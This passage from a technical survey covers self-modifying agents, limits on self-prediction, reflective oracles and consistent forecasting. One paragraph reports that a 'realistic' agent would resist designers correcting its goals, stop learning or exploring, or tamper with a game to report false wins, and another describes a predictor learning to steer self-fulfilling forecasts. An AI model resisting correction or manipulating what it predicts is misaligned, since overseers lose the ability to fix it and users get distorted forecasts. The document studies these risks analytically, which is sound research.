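The term *V* is the value of what follows, calculated by the same rule. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents both use their present utility function throughout. An ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, while a realistic agent expects the newly installed policy to choose its next action.

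Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent averages 0.5 per step when it tries to win, and it would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about the moves. Continuing to play properly is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 from the next step on.

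The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible, and makes it. The ignorant agent values its future at 5 with or without the rewrite, because it assumes it will keep playing well. It is therefore indifferent and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying after the rewrite, and that its play would then be worth only 1 by its current utility function, so it does not rewrite that function.

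The realistic agent needs both of its features, which are judging by its current goals and foreseeing how a change will affect its behaviour. The ignorant agent has only the first. The hedonistic agent would fail even with correct foresight, because it would foresee a future that its later goals would score as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic rule, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but no rewrite will make its behaviour worse by that function. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

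The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each rewrite would do, so the agent never has to prove that a successor is trustworthy. The proof also assumes a constant discount factor. This matters because a realistic agent has a reason to change its later behaviour whenever its later preferences would conflict with its present ones. For example, if the present-biased planner could rewrite itself, under the realistic rule it would register today and install a policy that does the task tomorrow, which raises the value of registering from −1 to 1. It would then be McClennen's resolute planner.

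"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's original goals. If its designers specified those goals badly and want to correct them, a realistic agent will resist. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove the random exploration that Kim and Lee built into Self-AIXI, because exploring usually lowers the reward it expects. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone but tampers with the chess program so that it reports wins.

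### Nearly perfect agents

One might expect an agent that optimises almost perfectly to be almost as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that it need not be. They consider an agent whose initial choice, including its choice of successor, is within ε of the best possible value. If it can rewrite itself, then by step *t* its expected shortfall can be as large as

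$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The initial choice is within ε of the best as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible shortfall is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved from then on. The agent can cause this loss with a single choice, by picking a successor that will behave terribly in 66 steps' time. That choice is still within ε of the best, because a total loss that far away counts for less than 0.01 today. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and whose policy is within ε of the best in every situation, never falls short by more than ε.

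Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the bound reaches its maximum after 8 steps.

Tětek and colleagues also study perfect optimisers that have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too low a discount factor. Such agents can lose value, but the bound on the loss doesn't grow with time and is the same whether or not they can rewrite themselves. For example, if each score in the utility function is off by at most 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2. A perfect optimiser with mistaken beliefs never installs a successor it judges worse, so its later versions keep acting on the same nearly correct beliefs.

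These are worst cases. Some agents come close to the bound for imperfect optimisers, but the theorem doesn't imply that a typical one will. How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that much less about the future, they lose at most ε by their own standard, but if they added the discount factor only to make planning easier to compute, they may care a great deal about step 67. Knowing that it is an imperfect optimiser might not help the agent, because its reasoning about its own errors could contain errors just as large.

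## What a program cannot compute about its own decisions

More experience or computing power would correct many of the faulty self-predictions described so far. But some programs will act contrary to any forecast of their behaviour that they can read before they act. Several impossibility proofs start from such programs, though these proofs rule out less than people often suppose.

### The diagonal argument

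Let *P* be any program that reads the text of another program and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. Now write a program *D* that obtains its own text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, runs *P* on that text, and outputs the opposite of the forecast:

$$\text{output of } D = 1-P(D)$$

If *P* forecasts 1, *D* outputs 0, and if *P* forecasts 0, *D* outputs 1. If *P* runs forever without giving a forecast, *D* runs forever too, so *P* fails in this case as well. Therefore no program can correctly forecast what every program will do.

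*D* was built to defeat *P*, but another program can still predict it. If *P* gives an answer, a second predictor *Q* can forecast *D* correctly by running *P* on *D* and reversing the result. Someone could then write another program to defeat *Q*, so every predictor fails on some program, though not all on the same one.

The proof works only if *D* receives the forecast before acting and then does the opposite. The forecast must also be a definite 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar machine that causes no contradiction if the device it consults may answer by flipping a coin.

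Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, design a physical version. A predictor forecasts which of two detectors a photon will reach, and a controller uses the forecast to send the photon to the other one. The predictor has a known time limit, so the controller can wait for the forecast and still act in time. Nothing in the set-up runs for ever, and the contradiction doesn't depend on quantum randomness.

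Alan Turing used the same kind of argument on the *halting problem*, the task of finding a procedure that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. For example, a program written to print the final digit of pi would run for ever (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If a procedure *H* solved the problem, a program could run *H* on its own text, then stop if *H* output "runs for ever" and loop for ever if *H* output "stops". *H* would be wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

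Predicting a program's output and predicting whether it halts are equally hard. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could predict any program's output by checking that it halts and then running it. Conversely, a method that predicted every program's output, including when there will be none, would also show which programs halt. Turing's result assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so within $2^n$ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and loop forever. In principle, one can find out which by running it for that many steps.

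### Lloyd's two claims

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies these ideas to decisions. His "decider" is a program that takes a yes-or-no problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. He first claims that no general method can determine, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be. This follows directly from the halting problem, and it also applies to a decider that tries to predict its own decisions.

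Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd then treats a decider that has not answered after *T* steps as having answered no. The deadline makes a general method of prediction possible, because a predictor can run the decider for *T* steps and see what it does. Lloyd's second claim is that any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider.

To prove this, number all the deciders and let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the decision that decider *d* reaches on problem *k* within the time limit. Suppose that some method always computes *f* within that limit. Then define a decider *g* by

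$$g(k)=\text{NOT } f(k,k)$$

This decider also meets the deadline, so it has a number in the list. When *g* receives its own number as the problem, its decision is both *f*(*g*, *g*), by the definition of *f*, and the opposite of *f*(*g*, *g*). Lloyd treats the reversal as taking no extra time. Strictly, the proof leaves open that a predictor could beat the deadline by the few steps that *g* needs for the reversal.

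Lloyd's proof shows that a method for predicting every decider is slow on some of them. Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself", which may be true of exact, step-by-step simulation, but the proof doesn't establish it for prediction in general. Lloyd also writes that predicting someone's decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them, which doesn't follow from a proof about the worst case. A decider that counts to a million and then always says yes can be predicted in a few steps. AlphaZero's network provides a more useful shortcut by estimating the result of a search before the search begins, though its estimates are sometimes wrong.

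A stronger claim is that a correct prediction must in some sense repeat the decision. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine a cook who makes a particular omelette on mornings when he remembers his late wife, and ask whether a computer that forecasts the omelette, however long it takes, must contain something that corresponds to the memory. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a machine that can reproduce the output of every program must simulate most programs step by step. Even if the conjecture is true, it is about machines that reproduce every program's output exactly, while a planner's self-model has to cover only one agent and can make some mistakes.

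### A budget for nested copies

Step-by-step simulation quickly becomes expensive when the simulated agent also simulates itself. Suppose that a planner has 1,000,000 steps and gives half of them to a simulated copy of itself. The copy gives half of its steps to a copy inside it, and so on. If no copy can decide anything in fewer than 1,000 steps, nine nested copies fit, because the *n*th copy gets

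$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^n}\text{ steps}$$

The ninth copy gets 1,953 steps, but a tenth would get only 977. Doubling the planner's budget adds one more copy, so a hundred nested copies would need more than $10^{33}$ steps.

Comparing several actions makes the nesting shallower. If the planner divides the same half of its budget between two copies, one per action, each copy gets a quarter of the steps of the one above it, and the nesting is only four deep. With ten actions, it is two deep. A learned self-model avoids this problem because predicting a later action takes about the same amount of computation however much planning originally produced the behaviour.

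None of the nested copies is exact, since each has fewer steps than the planner it represents. This matters if the planner would decide differently with 500,000 steps than with 1,000,000. In an extreme case, suppose that the planner and each copy output the opposite of what the copy inside them outputs, except for the innermost copy, which outputs 0 because it has no steps left to run a simulation. With nine nested copies, the planner outputs 1. Doubling its budget adds a tenth copy, and the planner outputs 0. Each simulation correctly represents a program with half the budget, but the planner's output keeps alternating however many times its budget is doubled.

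### Stopping the regress at a fixed level

The same regress arises when agents predict one another. Game theorists and AI researchers often end it by choosing a bottom level. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

Suppose a large group of players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average about 50. Level-1 players therefore choose about 33, level-2 players about 22, and level-3 players about 15. Each level requires only a short calculation, but the answer depends on what the theorist assumes about level 0. If level-0 players averaged 90 instead, level-2 players would choose 40.

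An *interactive POMDP* applies a similar idea to planning over time. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state of its environment and so assigns probabilities to the possible states. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of other agents, including what they believe about it. If this nesting of models is finite, a level-0 agent treats other agents' behaviour as part of the environment, and a higher-level agent considers only models in which other agents are at lower levels than its own.

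Assuming that other agents reason at a lower level guarantees that the calculation ends, but it prevents an agent from representing an equal. If everyone in the guessing game is at level 2, they all choose about 22 because they expect the others to choose 33. The winning number is then about 15, so they have all misjudged the group. No amount of observation can teach a level-2 planner that another agent is also at level 2, because its prior gives that hypothesis zero probability and therefore lacks a grain of truth. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it can't consider that it might be playing against an exact copy of itself.

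The work also grows quickly with the number of levels. An agent that considers ten models of the other agent, each containing ten models of the first, and so on for three levels, may have 1,000 bottom-level planning problems to solve. Researchers can merge similar models or drop unlikely ones, but this makes the predictions less accurate.

### Wolpert's limit on computers inside the universe

Unlimited speed and memory would remove the budget problem but not the diagonal one. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a proof that doesn't depend on how the predictor works or how powerful it is. He considers every history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history *u*, a device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes its program, its data and the question it faces, and a conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no.

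The device *infers* some quantity if, for every possible value, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history with that setup. Now let the quantity be the device's own conclusion, and let the question be whether that conclusion is no. A setup *x* that guaranteed the right answer would require

$$Y(u)=-Y(u)\quad\text{whenever } X(u)=x$$

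which is impossible. So no device can infer its own conclusion. The everyday equivalent is to ask someone, "Will you answer no to this question?" and insist on a yes or a no.

Wolpert also gives a version about predicting the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a computer displays a yes-or-no answer at noon. Let S be the set of states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display shows yes at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe will be *outside* S at one o'clock. The correct answer is yes exactly when the display shows no, so the computer will be wrong, even if its programmer gives it the correct answer in advance.

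Wolpert published an earlier proof about two computers in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*. The first must predict the second's answer, and the second must predict the opposite of the first's. They cannot both be right, because their answers would then have to be both the same and different. The proof assumes that the two computers are *distinguishable*, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Without this condition, mutual prediction may be possible, because the setups that lead to the contradiction may never occur together.

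The theorem allows one of the computers to predict the other, as long as the other can't also predict it. Wolpert applies this to a single computer by supposing that the universe could also contain an independent copy of it. The original then can't infallibly predict every physical system, because its copy is one of those systems. He points out that any computer humans could build would satisfy this assumption.

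Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. His theorems rule out a device that is guaranteed to answer every question correctly. He also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, so the theorems are consistent with astronomers predicting eclipses. They also don't imply that a planner will often be wrong when it predicts its own behaviour.

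### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers have discussed the clash between determinism and defiant agents since the 1960s. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe a predictor that must write down 0 or 1 as its forecast of what someone else will choose. The other person sees the forecast and always does the opposite. If the forecast is *P* and the response to it is *f*(*P*), a correct forecast has to satisfy

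$$P=f(P)$$

If a person always does the opposite of the forecast they are shown, a correct forecast *P* would have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. The universe can still be fully deterministic, and an observer outside it could work out both the forecast and the choice.

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, gives an example that needs only a simple circuit. A red bulb or a blue bulb will light at noon, and a predictor must press the button of the matching colour a minute earlier. The circuit detects which button the predictor presses and lights the other bulb. Knowing exactly how the circuit works doesn't help the predictor. To show that ignorance isn't the problem, Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor has a default answer, say blue. Everyone, including the predictor, can then know that the red bulb will light. But if the predictor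 used this knowledge to press red, the blue bulb would light instead.

Takács attributes the paradox to the impossibility of self-prediction, and rejects their view that it comes from the predictor's place in the physical world. She relies partly on Victor Gijsbers, who argues that the paradox comes from Turing's proof. The bulb case counts against Gijsbers's view because it involves no undecidable question. Turing's proof matters more when an agent tries to work out the predictor's forecast on its own.

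Takács also imagines Peter, whose brain works like a computer and who reads a forecast of his own decision on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so a forecast based on his earlier state may no longer be correct. A forecast can still be correct if it allows for the effect of being read. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that predictions can't account for this effect, citing adaptive control theory, which engineers use for systems that adjust to new information.

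Rummens and Cuypers call a solution to *P* = *f*(*P*) exceptional, which seems too pessimistic. With two options, there are only four deterministic ways to respond to a forecast: always choose 0, always choose 1, do as predicted, or do the opposite. At least one correct forecast exists in the first three cases. Even if there are many options and the response to each forecast is picked at random, the chance that no forecast is correct is about 37%.

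### What prediction can still do

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy. One subject, Bob, defies any forecast he sees. If it gives him at least a 50% chance of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if it gives a lower chance, he does. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob too, provided he doesn't see its forecast. Once he sees it, no probability it gives can be right, because his true chance of acting is 0 after any forecast of 50% or more and 1 after any lower forecast.

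Three assumptions conflict: the machine can accurately predict any process, Bob always defies forecasts about himself, and Bob can receive the machine's forecast. Askell is willing to give up the first, and doesn't find this very troubling because the failures occur where the prediction affects what is predicted. She notes that defying a *self*-prediction may be harder. If Bob can't help predicting his action correctly after he has formed the intention and before he acts, he can't defy that prediction.

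An outsider can therefore predict a defiant agent by keeping the forecast from it. Hiding the printed answer works only if Bob lacks the machine's program, its data or the time to run it before he acts. Otherwise he can work out the forecast himself and defy it. Wani and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for automated laboratories, which prevents the description of an experiment from reaching, through the predictor, any control that could change the result during the same run. The laboratory can still record the description and use it to set up later runs.

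Forecasts that the agent does see can also be useful if they don't have to be perfect. Lloyd cites work showing that every method of predicting decisions must sometimes fail, but that better methods can fail less and less often. A method can also answer "I don't know" in difficult cases. Lloyd grants that other people may be able to predict a choice that the person making it cannot. His example is his own order at a restaurant where he and his wife had lunch for years while he pored over the menu.

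Most planners have no reason to defy a forecast for its own sake. Someone who reads a correct forecast that they will help a neighbour mend a shed can still go and help. But ordinary goals can also lead an agent to defy a forecast, as Bob's temperament does. The agent in Damascus only wants to stay alive, yet it defies its own forecast if it chooses by causal value. A person hiding from an accurate predictor has the same problem, and so does a goalkeeper facing a penalty taker who can guess which way the goalkeeper will dive.

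## Consistent self-prediction through fixed points

If a goalkeeper sees the forecast and dives the other way, neither "left" nor "right" can be a correct forecast. A correct forecast is much easier to find when forecasts can be probabilities or proportions. Suppose a pollster announces that a fraction *P* of voters will choose a candidate, and a fraction *f*(*P*) then do. The poll is correct if *P* = *f*(*P*). If *f* has no jumps, at least one such *P* exists, because *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of *f* must meet the line *y* = *P*. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a result of this kind in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), they were answering claims that correct public predictions of social events are impossible.

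This argument doesn't apply to Askell's Bob because his response jumps at 50%. To respond this way, he has to know whether the forecast is above or below 50%, however close to 50% it is.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no program could. An oracle for the halting problem would let a planner predict any ordinary program, but not programs that consult the same oracle, such as the planner itself. A planner with a stronger oracle could predict those programs, but not programs that consult the stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same problem for predictors that learn from data. With any deterministic oracle, the best predictor for a natural class of hypotheses makes forecasts that no program using that oracle can compute.

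Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the ladder with an oracle that answers questions about the programs that consult it. Each question names a program *M* and a fraction *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above *p*. For programs that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the oracle is *reflective* if

$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{it answers yes},\qquad P(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{it answers no}$$

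If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The defiant program *D* from the diagonal argument asks the oracle whether *D* outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that *D* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below one half, *D* would usually output 1, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time and *x* would be 1. If *x* were above one half, *D* would usually output 0, so the oracle would have to answer no every time and *x* would be 0. The only consistent value is one half. *D* then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the oracle may answer at random.

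Asking more than once doesn't help *D*. Suppose it asks twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are yes. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*². The consistent value of *x* is about 0.71, so *D* still outputs 1 half the time.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that ordinary randomisation isn't enough to predict every opponent's next move exactly. If an ordinary program could print the exact probability that *D* outputs 1, *D* could run that program, compare the number with one half and do the opposite. A reflective oracle never gives *D* the exact number. *D* can estimate it as closely as it likes by asking about different values of *p*, but it can't reliably tell a probability of exactly one half from one very slightly above or below.

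To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues consider tables that list a probability of "yes" for every question and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. Each question asks whether a program's probability of outputting 1 exceeds some number *p*. A second table counts as a correction of the first if it meets two conditions. Each program's probability must follow from the first table's values for the program's state one step later. Each answer must be yes if the first table puts the program's probability above *p* and no if it puts it below. At exactly *p*, the answer may be yes with any probability, which fills in the jump between no and yes. A generalisation of the polling argument, related to Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, then shows that some table is a correction of itself. That table describes a reflective oracle, although the proof gives no method for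 finding it.

The definition can also cover programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle has to answer as if the probability of a 1 were a fixed number, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. They also can't both foresee a definite pair of choices, because the player who would lose would switch to the other side of the coin.

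With a reflective oracle, each player needs to ask only one question. Let *U* be its expected payoff from an action, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The player describes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E=1)=\tfrac12\big(1+U(\text{heads})-U(\text{tails})\big)$$

The player asks the oracle whether *P*(*E* = 1) is above one half, which is true exactly when heads is the better choice, and shows heads if the answer is yes. *E* refers to the other player's program, which asks about a program that refers back to the first player's program. This doesn't cause an endless loop, because each player asks the oracle instead of running a simulation.

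Let *m* and *n* be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. The matcher's *E* outputs 1 with probability *n*, and the mismatcher's with probability 1 − *m*. If *n* were above one half, the matcher would always show heads, the mismatcher would always show tails, and *n* would be 0. If *n* were below one half, *n* would be 1 by the same reasoning. So *n* is one half, and so is *m*, by a similar argument. These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly.

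Classical game theory starts from a list of the players, whereas here a player's opponent is just part of the program that describes the world. This doesn't settle whether a player's own choice is evidence about what its opponent will choose. These players choose actions by their causal value, so two exact copies would still defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The grain of truth problem

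The players above know each other's programs, whereas a learner has to work out what its opponents are doing. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied learners who repeat a game, see every move, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose a best response. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that those beliefs give some weight to the other players' actual strategies. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

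It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of its members a player faces. One example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and defect from then on, or defect permanently as soon as anyone else does. This class leaves out even the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. The class of all computable strategies is large enough to be interesting, but a best response to beliefs about all of them generally isn't computable, so it falls outside the class.

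For a long time, the main results were negative. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, for a broad range of games, no class of strategies meets four conditions together:

- players learn to predict each other;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
- for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some minimum probability;
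- every player has a nearly best response within the class.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games with small random amounts added to the payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and the random changes almost never leave an exact tie. So the players don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit their predictions.

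Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found the first large solution in 2016, using reflective oracles. They concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in, and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies that proof. Its class contains every strategy that a program can carry out using one particular reflective oracle. The paper constructs a program in the class that acts as a weighted mixture of the whole class, which can serve as a player's beliefs about an opponent. The program uses its own source code to query the oracle about its own probabilities. The class also contains best responses. An ordinary program might never finish comparing two equally good actions to more and more decimal places, but the oracle settles a tie by answering at random.

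In matching pennies, players who know the game but not each other's strategies therefore end up close to random play, provided they care mostly about the current round. If the players don't know the game either, the paper's solution is for them to explore by *Thompson sampling*. Each player samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then samples again. The probability that a player is playing close to a best response then tends to 1, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist.

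The solution avoids Nachbar's theorem by using a diagonal argument to break the third condition. One strategy in the class queries the oracle at step *t* for what program number *t* would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number *n*, and at step *n* it takes an action to which the diagonal strategy assigns zero probability.

The reply to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Payoffs in the new setting must be computable, which rules out changing them by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the players' expected payoffs tie exactly, because its answers determine how programs that never finish are counted. The ties that keep players randomising therefore depend on an arbitrary feature of the oracle, and the players couldn't have learned them from the game.

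### How hard these agents are to compute

Something is *limit-computable* if a program can make a series of guesses at it that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nothing shows when it has settled. The halting problem is an example. To guess whether a given program halts, a second program can run it, starting with the guess "runs forever" and switching to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it remains "runs forever", the guesses don't show whether it is final.

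AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers. According to Wyeth and Hutter, its exact choices may not even be limit-computable. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Reflective AIXI, an agent that uses such an oracle, belongs to its own class of hypotheses, and a program can approximate it better and better the longer the program runs. So the agent seems to become easier to compute by considering more worlds than AIXI does. This holds only for suitable oracles, because for any probability distribution, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable.

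A predictor that belongs to its own class also has an advantage in learning. Joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as data, learns deterministic rules if its probabilities are normalised, but it is an open question whether it also learns rules that involve chance. Kusum proves that a reflective version of its predictor does. Suppose that each observation copies the last action 90% of the time. A hybrid hypothesis could use the predictor's own forecasts for the actions and the 90% rule for the observations. This hybrid is computable from the predictor, so it belongs to the class and has positive weight, and the predictor can't do much worse than it overall. The two differ only on the observations, so the predictor's forecasts of the observations approach the correct odds, whatever chooses the actions. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, and leaving out a fixed constant, the expected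 number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is *calibrated* on every possible sequence. Roughly, if it gives a probability near 70% on enough occasions, the event happens on about 70% of them. Suppose Bob reads a forecast every day and acts only if it is below 50%. If the forecasts were well below 50% on infinitely many days, he would act on all of those days, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same goes for forecasts well above 50%. The forecasts must therefore approach 50%, and in the long run Bob acts on half the days. Each forecast is still a poor prediction for its own day, because anyone who has seen it knows for certain what Bob will do.

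### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues apply these ideas to embedded agents. They show that such agents can use an ordinary reflective oracle, and also propose a different one. Their *reflective universal inductor* is a predictor ρ that averages over all programs of a certain kind, giving more weight to simpler ones. The programs can consult an oracle that answers questions about ρ, such as whether ρ gives the next bit more than a 70% chance of being 1. Although ρ therefore averages over programs whose behaviour depends on ρ, they prove that a consistent ρ exists. In any universe that one of these programs generates, ρ's predictions almost surely become accurate, including its predictions of agents that use ρ.

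Programs that never finish add nothing to ρ's predictions, so the oracle does not affect how they are counted. This requires all the agents to have the same prior, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle works for agents with different priors. A program must also fix a limit on how many oracle queries it will make before producing each bit of output. An exact plan for an unlimited future could need infinitely many queries, so these agents can only approximate one.

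Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents have "infinite-order theory of mind". In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others. First-order reasoning predicts what someone will do, second-order reasoning takes into account that they are predicting you, and so on. A level-*k* player stops after *k* rounds of this. An agent that uses ρ skips the rounds and looks up a prediction that already accounts for everyone else's use of the same predictions, so another round of "you predict that I predict" would change nothing. "Infinite-order" therefore refers to the consistency of the predictions rather than to an endless chain of thought, and the term leaves open whether the agents have mental states.

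Consistent predictions don't guarantee good choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can permanently fall short of the best response to its own beliefs, even when those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The agent never tests what it believes about the actions it avoids. The result applies to Self-AIXI. It also refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that only exotic lists of environments violate their off-policy condition, because the failure occurs with a standard simplicity prior if the programming language used to measure simplicity is suitably chosen. The problem goes away if the agent plans further and further ahead with increasingly accurate calculations.

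### One oracle for everyone

All these results about several agents assume that the agents consult the same oracle. Consider two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each pass on the left or the right. This game has three Nash equilibria: both pass on the left, both pass on the right, or each chooses at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. Drivers who share an oracle that favours the left will both pass on the left. If one driver's oracle favours the left and the other's favours the right, each will confidently predict a safe passage, but they will crash.

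Meulemans and colleagues call what the shared oracle provides "precomputed consistency" and hope to find methods that don't need it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* also finds the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, though it suggests that members of a common culture might come close. The assumption is much less demanding when a single planner is predicting itself, because the planner can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. The world doesn't need to contain an oracle, as long as the planner's hypotheses include the world.

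The theory also doesn't explain which consistent answer an oracle gives. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether their inductor is unique even for a fixed prior. Heitzig considers this problem for an AI system that makes public predictions. In one example, a founder asks the system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. Any rule for choosing among these numbers gives the system some influence over whether the company succeeds, and a capable system might learn to use that influence.

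Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, with no discretion over which set. It must be the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could come about if people acted on any part of it. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, this is the interval between the probability without any announcement and the consistent value reached from there by repeatedly announcing a probability and updating it. If the start-up's chance would be 0.3 without an announcement, and announcements between 0.1 and 0.8 push it down towards 0.1, the answer is "between 0.1 and 0.3". This works for someone who wants an honest forecast but is less useful to a planner. For example, if each driver learns only that the other will pass on the left with a probability between 0 and 1, each still has to pick a side.

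### What a bounded version would have to show

A real planner has limited time and memory, but there is no bound on how long a limit-computable planner's guesses can take to settle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will usually lack a grain of truth, and they don't know whether the benefits then fade gradually or collapse.

A computer can find an oracle when a fixed, finite list of programs query it only about each other and each program makes a limited number of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn this search into a search for a Nash equilibrium. With *n* possible queries and at most *B* queries per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Ten possible queries and a limit of three per program give 70 players, so the method quickly becomes impractical.

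A bounded version would also have to tolerate small errors, but a small error can completely change an exact best response. In matching pennies, if the matcher thinks that the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5, it switches from random play to showing heads every time. One remedy is a gradual response, in which the matcher's probability of showing heads rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the advantage of heads over tails in the chance of winning goes from −0.1 to 0.1. The same error then moves that probability only from 0.5 to 0.51. The matcher will sometimes choose the slightly worse side, but this lowers its chance of winning each round by at most 0.0125. A designer would need a similar bound for long plans, where errors can build up from step to step.

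The predictions should also settle as the planner gets more computing power. When nested copies each did the opposite of the next, the answer changed every time the planner's computing budget doubled. A bounded fixed-point method should instead give probabilities that stay close to one half as the budget grows, even though the planner it predicts uses at least as much computation as the method itself.

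Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart to ρ in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict each other. The network makes predictions without simulating any agent, so it avoids an infinite regress. But its predictions are a fixed point only if they stay accurate once the agents start using them. Testing this requires giving the agents the new predictions, observing how their behaviour changes, and checking whether further training makes predictions and behaviour converge or whether each keeps changing in response to the other. Old records aren't enough, because the agents in them were responding to earlier predictions.

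## Proofs about oneself and trust in a later self

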